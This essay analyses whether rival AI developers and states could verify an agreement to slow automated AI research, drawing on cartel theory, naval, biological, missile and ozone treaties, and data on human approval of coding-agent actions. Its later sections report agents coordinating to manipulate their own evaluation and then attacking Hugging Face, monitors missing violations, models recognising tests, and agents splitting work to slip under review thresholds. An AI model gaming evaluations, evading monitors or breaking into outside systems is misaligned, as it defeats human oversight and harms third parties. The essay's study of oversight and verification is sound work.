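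Real cartels usually avoid such automatic punishment. American sugar refiners let an accused firm try to prove its innocence before their trade body, the Sugar Institute. Outside the South, they generally ignored or matched violations rather than abandoning the whole agreement. AI developers could also investigate before punishing, if they could do so before a real cheat got too far ahead.

Knowing more about a rival can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a powerful AI, in which teams of randomly different ability can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. When ability and cutting corners matter equally, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows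 anyone's ability, even its own. If every team knows everyone's ability, the chance rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams reduce the danger, however, when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The model doesn't include an agreement, and its teams learn about one another's ability, not their compliance. But an inspection could easily reveal both, so inspectors should show that a developer is keeping the rules without revealing how close it is to its next advance.

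### Punishments that hurt the punisher

States face a harder version of the problem, because no authority above them can penalize them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study treaties that members must enforce themselves. One is a repeated game in which members can make only threats they would still want to carry out when the time came. In both models, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource it protects.

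How many parties can keep an agreement depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 is a small number for others. In his model, the number that can cooperate fully falls as the total gains from cooperation rise. To punish a country that cheats, the others have to stop cooperating, and the more they gain from cooperation, the more tempted they are to forgive the cheating and keep cooperating.

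This is discouraging for AI, where the gains from cooperation could be very large. If the United States caught China secretly automating its research, it could drop its own limits in response, but that would expose Americans to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, so China might doubt that the United States would do it. A penalty that harms the punisher less, such as cutting off chip supplies, is easier to believe. The history of arms treaties is a better test of such threats than these models are.

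### Why unequal parties may matter more

Two unequal parties may be less able to keep an agreement than six equal ones. In the textbook cartel, a firm with a share s of the joint profit complies if δ^T is at least 1 − s, where δ is the discount factor per period and T is the number of periods it takes to detect cheating. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on the firm with the smallest share. If two firms split the profit 85 to 15 and detection takes one period, the smaller firm complies only if δ is at least 0.85, whereas six equal firms would each need about 0.83.

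That calculation assumes that a small firm can take the whole market, but an AI developer with few chips may gain little by cheating. The leader may then be harder to keep in the agreement, because it would lose the least in an open race. Suppose that two developers each earn 10 by complying and 12 by cheating, and that after a collapse the weaker would earn 2 and the stronger 9. The weaker then needs a δ of only 0.20 to keep complying, while the stronger needs 0.67.

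Unequal parties also find it harder to agree on terms. In the 1930s, when American law temporarily let many industries fix prices, pasta makers still could not do it, because the price that suited large, low-cost producers was very different from the one that suited small ones. A study of 151 British industries, described in Levenstein and Suslow's survey, found that collusion was more common in industries dominated by fewer firms, but only up to a point. Its author suggests that the most concentrated industries tend to contain very unequal firms, which makes collusion harder.

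The frontier actors are very unequal, especially in compute. A fixed limit on capability would stop the leader first and give the others time to catch up. A rule that slowed everyone by the same proportion would preserve the leader's advantage, which the others might refuse to accept. The parties could agree on compensation in advance, as the cartels did. For example, followers could get access to safety research or computing power in return for accepting a lasting gap.

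## What happened when a few rivals agreed to restrain themselves before?

In 1922 five naval powers with very unequal fleets agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits lasted 14 years. Three later agreements covered biological weapons, missiles and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Of these four agreements, the two with the fewest parties have ended, while the two that nearly every state has joined remain in force. The theory of small groups would suggest the opposite, so the details of each case matter.

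| Agreement | Parties | What it limited | Means of checking | Who stood outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 5 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Notices about new ships; no inspections | Germany, which another treaty restricted, and smaller navies | Lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 187 by 2024 | All biological weapons | Annual reports since 1987; no inspections | A few states | In force, despite a huge secret Soviet programme |
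| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | 2 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchange, satellites, and inspections until 2001 | China and all other states with missiles | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | About two dozen at first, now every UN member | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports, trade licences, air measurements | Nobody by now | In force |

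### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty covered aircraft carriers and capital ships, which were mostly battleships. Once existing capital ships had been replaced, the United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons of them, Japan could have 315,000, and France and Italy could each have 175,000. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The full text (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924) lists 28 American ships for scrapping, 13 of them unfinished. According to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the powers wanted to avoid an expensive race that would leave none of them better off.

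The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid a new ship's keel, how large the ship would be and when the yard completed it. A government could still understate a ship's weight, but battleships took years to build and were very hard to hide.

The treaty also barred the parties' shipyards from building oversized warships for other countries, and it barred the parties from selling or giving their own warships to a foreign navy. An AI agreement could similarly stop its members from supplying outsiders with advanced chips or model weights.

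However, the rivals could still compete in smaller ships, because cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns did not count towards any tonnage limit. Negotiators failed to close this gap at Geneva in 1927 but reached an agreement in London in 1930.

The fixed ratio caused more lasting trouble. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratio did not reflect the importance of its maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship. Japan resented having a smaller share than the United States. In return, all three Pacific powers had agreed not to strengthen their bases across much of the region, which made a smaller fleet less risky, but Japan still let the treaty lapse.

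Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty. It lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, but only if the other Washington powers joined, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Scharre and Lamberth describe this as an "escalator clause" that would raise the limits if Japan stayed out. An AI pacing agreement could include a similar clause that raises its capability threshold if an outsider passes it.

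The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice from any country that wanted to end it. That was useful when a battleship took years to build, but AI developers go through several generations of models in two years.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives nobody the power to inspect. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. But from 1973 to 1991 it ran Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Biopreparat stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some of its agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989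 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Since 1987 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have had to report every year on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, carried on for four more years. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect companies' secrets. Its ambassador also objected that a country that cheated could still hide work at sites it had no duty to declare.

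Scharre and Lamberth count the convention among the more successful bans, despite the violations, because most states have given up the weapons. But Wasil and colleagues treat it as a warning about relying on what states report about themselves. The warning is more relevant to an agreement on automated AI research, because such an agreement would also restrict work inside laboratories.

### Missiles

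The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the only one of the four under which rivals inspected each other's military sites. Within three years the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to *State Department on 1987 INF Missile Treaty* (2001). Inspectors first visited every declared site, 31 American and 133 Soviet, to check the figures. Each side could then make 20 short-notice visits a year, later reduced to 15 and then 10. Up to 30 inspectors could also stay permanently at one missile plant in each country. Over 13 years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors 540.

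The inspectors went only to declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to find secret ones. Flight tests made violations easier to detect, because a country had to test a banned type of missile in flight to maintain or improve it, and the other side could detect the test. Some checks needed special equipment. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

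The INF Treaty had two parties, but it also needed cooperation from other countries. Many of the missiles stood in allied countries such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that inspections there required those countries' consent. If the United States and China agreed to restrain AI development, they would face a similar difficulty with companies that train models in data centres abroad.

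Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile in its annual reports from 2014 to 2018. Russia denied this. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile as its legal grounds. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build missiles that the treaty prohibited the United States from building. It is hard to know whether either reason alone would have been enough. The treaty was easier to negotiate with only two parties, but that left out China, whose growing arsenal became an argument for withdrawing.

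### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and a few chemical companies made most of the world's supply. Countries that cut production risked seeing it move to countries that had not joined the protocol.

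The protocol reduced this risk by restricting trade with non-members. Its original Article 4 (UN Environment Programme, *Control of trade with non-Parties*) required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. Members would later also have to stop importing from them listed products that contained the chemicals. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members.

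Other members were penalized for exporting to non-members through the way their consumption was calculated. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). If a country made 1,000 tonnes and exported 300 to members of the protocol, its consumption was 700 tonnes, but if the 300 went to non-members, its consumption was the full 1,000, which used up more of its allowance.

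Each new member made staying out more costly, because outsiders lost another customer and another supplier. Every country eventually joined, partly because of the trade measures, but also because industry was developing substitutes and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their production and license their imports and exports. Scientists can also check the results independently by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Further measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Automated AI research produces nothing comparable that outsiders can sample.

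Control over advanced chips could give members of an AI agreement similar leverage over outsiders. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict chip supplies to states that stayed out. However, refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals and still sell refrigerators, whereas an AI developer that gave up automated research would have no obvious substitute to keep it level with its rivals.

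### How far four cases can take the argument

The cases show that distrustful rivals can agree to destroy valuable weapons and let each other's inspectors watch. They also show that a state can hide a programme with tens of thousands of staff for more than 15 years if nobody has the right to inspect it.

Four cases are too few to show how likely such outcomes are or to separate their causes. The missile treaty had inspectors, unlike the biological one, but missiles are also much easier to see than germs, so either difference could explain why the results differed. The number of signatures is also a poor guide, since the Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties, yet its largest known breach depended on the decisions of one government.

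The table also includes only well-known agreements that governments signed. It omits a 1932 conference at which 31 nations tried and failed to limit armies and other forces. Including that conference would make large groups look worse. Any cheating that nobody discovered is missing from the record too. Hatz notes that historians of nuclear policy face the same problem, since they often have to reason from a single case and can't know what would have happened otherwise.

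### What researchers take from arms control

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that arms control works better with fewer countries, and that it was easier during the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree. Consistent with this, only the United States and Russia, of nine nuclear-armed countries, have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. But having only two parties did not protect their last such treaty, New START. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

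Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, because they are so useful. This is a bad sign for limits on the most capable AI, which governments and companies value highly. They would give up much less under a narrow rule, such as one keeping AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

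Narrow rules also need careful wording. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack released the gas from canisters, so it was technically legal. AI agreements could leave a similar loophole. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that most proposals would cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute, because compute is easy to detect and count. A developer might stay under the limit in training and improve the model afterwards. The Washington treaty scheduled its review of new technology for eight years after it took effect, whereas one proposal described in the paper would revise compute thresholds every couple of months.

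Baker's main lesson is to start with a weak system and strengthen it. In the early 1990s Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons at secret sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had designed its inspections mainly for declared sites. Governments then expanded the agency's powers. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, all of which replaced weaker ones. This approach depends on the parties surviving the first failure. If a single breach could give an AI developer a lasting lead, the parties might not get the chance to improve the system.

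Inspections also seem to work better when they are routine. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member has ever used this right, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. Demanding one amounts to an accusation. The missile treaty's annual quotas let inspectors visit without either side accusing the other.

### Where the comparison breaks down

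Inspectors could watch a missile being cut up and know it was gone. Deleting an AI model proves much less, because a copy may exist elsewhere. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile. Models also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but nobody can yet examine a neural network and prove to everyone's satisfaction that it is safe. They also stress that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons.

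AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. The INF Treaty took seven years to negotiate. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page.

The comparison is strongest for computing hardware. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs through their chips would be no harder than some problems nuclear inspectors have solved. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where governments would resist detailed inspection. An agreement between armed forces to require human approval would therefore be among the hardest to check. Even in a data centre, counting chips would not reveal whether a person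 had read an agent's proposal before approving it.

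## Why is it hard to check that a rival keeps humans in the loop?

A log entry marked "approved" looks the same whether somebody studied the proposal or clicked without reading it, so inspectors could not tell from a rival's logs whether anyone had reviewed a given proposal. The rival could also turn off the approval step without leaving a trace, or do the forbidden work in a building the inspectors never visit, and it would have legitimate reasons for keeping them out. The two sides might also disagree about what they had promised.

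### Approval without review

The officers who approved an AI system's targets were formally humans in the loop, even though they spent as little as twenty seconds on each one. Civilian reviewers can be even faster. Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a computer system had picked out for rejection, according to internal records that ProPublica obtained in 2023.

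There is better data on programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work. In each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

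Mistakes had no real consequences for the testers because they were working in a practice environment, and they may take more care with their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to make approval by software the default. In "auto mode", a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each step in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through.

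This is a problem for an approval agreement. A developer that replaced its reviewers with a classifier could argue, correctly by this test, that it had made its agents safer. But people would no longer be making the decisions, and a single fault in the classifier could affect every decision at once. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

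Many users have stopped approving individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. By August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode is the default for Anthropic's own staff. So at one of the three leading developers, programming agents normally act without a person approving each step. Anthropic says this openly, but if it had denied it, an outsider would have had trouble finding out.

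### A switch that leaves no trace

A Claude Code user can change modes with a keystroke, and an administrator can change the default for a whole organisation. Garner Health, an American company, switched all 550 of its employees to auto mode by changing the default. The switch required no new equipment and would not have visibly changed its offices.

Some weapons, such as the American Patriot air-defence system, have for decades been able to run in either of two modes. In one, an operator must order each launch. In the other, the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless the operator intervenes. Both modes use the same radar, launchers and missiles, so no instrument pointed at a Patriot battery would show which mode its crew had chosen. By contrast, inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons.

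An inspector who looked at the screen would learn little more than which mode the system was in at that moment. Harack and colleagues note that the acceptable gap between nuclear inspections depends on the "break out time", roughly how long a country would need to build a bomb. If that is a year, a visit every few months leaves time to react. A software setting can be changed in about a second, so no schedule of visits could be frequent enough. Crews also have most reason to choose the automatic mode when many missiles are coming at once, and no inspector will be there then. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today, and expect five years of serious work to raise it only to "limited".

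It is hard for outsiders to tell from a company's speed whether it has stopped requiring human approval. Such a company might work faster, since its agents would no longer have to wait for people. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. But outsiders see only finished products, months later, and progress can speed up for other reasons.

### Showing that something never happens

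A developer can prove that it has a review team by introducing the team, but to prove that no agent anywhere in the company works without review, it would have to account for everything its agents do. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds. Similarly, it can convincingly describe what one team does but will struggle to show that no other team is doing something else.

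Checking is hard even for a company examining its own records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work to identify four security tests in which a model had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Anthropic owned those records and could search all of them, but inspectors from a rival would have to negotiate for access and would then need some assurance that nobody had removed the relevant transcripts.

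Inspectors could check a random sample instead. If they read n transcripts and find no breach, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 30,000 would show that the rate is below one in 10,000. To rule out a rate of one in 120 million, they would need about 360 million clean transcripts. Sampling could thus show whether a developer had abandoned review across the company, which may be the breach that matters most to a rival. It would almost certainly miss a single small team that had done so, and it covers only the transcripts the developer hands over.

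A developer may not know whether its own AI agents are under human control. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises this account from a letter to the British prime minister by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. If a rival had asked OpenAI during those five days whether its agents were under control, the company could have said yes in good faith.

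Harack and colleagues describe three ways to make checking easier. The parties can declare their sites, projects and staff, which gives inspectors a limited number of claims to test. Inspectors can look for gaps and contradictions in the declarations. They can also account for a resource whose total is known, above all computing power, because a chip busy with declared work is unavailable for secret work.

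Even a small unexplained share can still be a lot of computing power. If inspectors accounted for 95% of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the missing 85,000 would exceed the capacity of Huawei's entire data centre at Horinger.

### What an inspection gives away

To convince a rival that a human weighed a decision, a developer would have to show what the decision was about. A full record of approved training runs would reveal their size, their timing and the ideas behind them, which are among the most valuable things the company owns. A similar record could endanger an armed force, because an enemy who learned that each launch approval takes ten seconds could work out how many missiles to send at once to outpace the approvals.

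Inspections that verify compliance can also expose sensitive information, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much an inspector sees beyond what the agreement requires, and how much the other side's spies have already learned. An inspection does no harm if they already know everything it might reveal, but few developers could be sure of that. Chip locations are a simple example. Inspectors would like to confirm that every chip is at its declared address, but a military that depends on those chips will not want an adversary to have a list of the addresses.

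A party that keeps inspectors out is not necessarily cheating. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. A rival cannot easily tell whether a party is refusing inspection out of this kind of fear or to hide a violation, and may assume it is cheating.

AI companies already limit what outsiders may publish about them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's account of its own risks and was written for METR, an independent evaluator. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They also expect different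 terms in future. Still, such an arrangement would do little to reassure a competitor, because the absence of a bad review means very little when the company could have blocked one.

Inspection also gets harder as the number of developers grows. If every developer inspected every other, two developers would need two sets of inspections, five would need 20 and eleven would need 110, and each company would reveal its secrets to all its competitors. A shared inspectorate would need only one set per developer, but every developer would have to trust it. Much of the technical work on logs and chips aims to resolve this conflict between verification and secrecy with checks that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else.

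### One person and a hundred agents

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Hardly any government would object to that sentence. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fuller version, in which AI does only what humans instruct and allows people to intervene. This version does not specify whether a person has to approve anything, or how many agents one person may instruct.

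At two frontier developers, AI agents already work more hours than the people directing them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked, counting only agents that worked interactively with staff. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything her agents produced. At OpenAI, according to ai-monitor's report on the AISI letter, each researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

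An employee who directs a hundred agents, each making 60 decisions a day, would have 6,000 decisions to review. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, she would have 4.8 seconds for each and would pass her fiftieth after four minutes. If she then did no better than Anthropic's testers did at that point, she would catch about one in twenty dangerous decisions for the rest of the day.

| Arrangement | Decisions each person sees in a day | Time for each |
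|---|---|---|
| One reviewer approves everything | 6,000 | 4.8 seconds |
| 25 reviewers share the work | 240 | 2 minutes |
| Software passes 1% to one reviewer | 60 | 8 minutes |
| One reviewer takes 12 reserved decisions | 12 | 40 minutes |

Only the first two arrangements put a human in the loop for every decision, and the first does so in name only. The other two give the person time to think, but something else decides what reaches her. Anthropic's internal monitoring resembles the third row, except that a much smaller share reaches a person. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work on the company's internal platform at once. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people looked at roughly 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

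Her control then depends on how well the filter works. Faisal reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the known safety violations in transcripts it reviewed, and 51% when it could also read the other model's reasoning. Leading models are also becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A list of reserved decisions avoids some of this dependence because the parties write it themselves. But somebody still has to recognise a reserved decision, and an agent could split one costly experiment into twenty cheaper ones that each fall below the threshold.

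Suppose one person supervises a hundred AI agents and can stop any of them, but has less than five minutes a day to watch each one. She is in control if control means being able to stop any agent, but not if it means understanding what she approves. Two rivals could sign the same promise to keep humans in control, follow different definitions, and each sincerely accuse the other of cheating. An agreement could prevent this by replacing the word "control" with quantities, such as a maximum number of decisions per reviewer, but negotiators would find these much harder to settle than a general promise.

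### Signs that are harder to fake

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how well they oversee their agents' actions, alongside figures on automation and computing power. These reports would at least give inspectors something to measure, but the useful measures are those that a developer could fake only by doing most of the real work.

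Review time is the easiest evidence to collect. If the median approval takes two seconds, at least half of approvals are too quick for the reviewer to have read the material. Long review times prove less, because a reviewer can leave a window open without reading it, and software can add a delay. Staff numbers are a better test because inspectors can count reviewers, check the payroll and interview a few of them. A developer that claims two minutes of review for each of 6,000 decisions a day needs about 25 full-time reviewers. If its agents produce more than its staff could read, inspectors can tell that it isn't reviewing everything without seeing any secret documents. But they can't tell from staff numbers whether a company with enough reviewers is using them well.

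Rejection rates are some evidence of how carefully people review what AI agents ask to do. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that people do exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. An agreement might therefore work better if it required approval of plans rather than single steps. But a low rejection rate can also mean that the agents are good, and the rate should fall as they improve. If a treaty set a minimum rate, a developer could meet it by having agents submit a few bad proposals for people to reject.

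Inspectors could test reviewers' attention directly by slipping faulty proposals into a developer's queue and counting how many the reviewers caught. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. Inspectors would not need to plant many errors. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, inspectors could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 56% and 94%, far above the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed.

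Planting errors to test a rival's human reviewers would be difficult. Inspectors would need access to the rival's working systems, which is the kind of access developers least want to give. They would also have to ensure that an approved error never took effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw. With weapons, they could run such tests only in exercises. The errors would have to resemble real ones, and a subtle flaw in the design of an experiment is much harder to invent, and to catch, than a command that deletes a database. A developer might also use its own models to detect the planted errors and warn the reviewers. In AISI's evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of runs that it was being examined, so a model might well recognise a planted proposal.

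Planting test proposals in the review queue is worth the trouble because reviewers who can't tell which ones are planted have to read them all. But the test works only on the queue that inspectors can reach, and a developer could run a second group of agents whose proposals nobody reviews.

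## What do published figures reveal about a rival's automation?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far a frontier developer has automated its own research. In August 2026, its AI model Claude was involved in over 90% of the company's research and development, led about a quarter of it, and did none of it alone. A rival would need to know exactly what each figure counts before using it to judge whether Anthropic was keeping an agreement.

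### Counting code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company counts lines of production code that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and the code not attributed to Claude includes code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders had given an estimate of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code. In a later securities filing, the company said Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. If the filing used the broader count, some of the apparent rise since May comes from the change in definition.

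Output per engineer has grown even faster. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, code contributed in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

An outsider can check these numbers against each other. If output is 45 times higher and Claude writes 90% of it, each engineer still accounts for 4.5 times as much other code as in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more by hand. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for the human part to stay at its 2024 level. So either the true share is well above 90%, other software generates much of the rest, or the two figures count different things.

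These figures don't measure how much faster the research itself is going. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of code, it probably made engineers less than twice as productive, since it lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader of a post by Kwa, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, made a related point. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise means engineers now write far more code for each unit of other work, and some of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

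### Who leads the research

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes a different method, which produced the estimate that Claude led 26% of research and development in August. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned a level on Epoch AI's six-step automation scale.

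Over 90% of the work reached at least the "AI collaborates" level, where agents work under close direction, and none of it was fully autonomous.

| Measure of automation at Anthropic | Figure | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | May |
| Code contributions written by Claude | Over 90% | September |
| Research and development in which AI at least collaborates | Over 90% | August |
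| Research and development that AI leads | 26% | August |
| Research and development that AI does with full autonomy | 0% | August |

Even if all of these figures are accurate, someone could quote the second or third row to argue that Anthropic had nearly automated itself, or either of the last two to argue that people were still in charge.

It can be just as unclear how automated a single project was. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and they designed every experiment. AI did almost all of the work as measured in hours, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the project was not fully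 autonomous.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement against that of its researchers. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed the model only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A Claude judge that was shown how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Anthropic's researchers still had something important to add in the spring of 2026, although an outsider could not have guessed this from the share of code written by AI.

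### Other developers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published an equivalent of the 26% figure. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that almost all its engineers used Codex, its programming agent, and that they were merging 70% more code changes each week. It has also announced targets, including an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a rival can't infer from a target how far the company has got. The closest thing to a measure of research automation is the UK AI Security Institute's figure of nearly six days of agent work per researcher per day.

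Google's executives have told investors that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code as of October 2024 and about half by early 2026. These figures cover the whole company, most of which does not build frontier models, so DeepMind's share could be much higher or lower.

Chinese developers disclose even less. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, said in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of one of its research teams. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published no comparable figures. An American company that agreed to limit its automation therefore couldn't use published figures to check whether its Chinese competitors had done the same.

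### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff had a much closer look at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined whether AI was speeding up research there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

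METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace.

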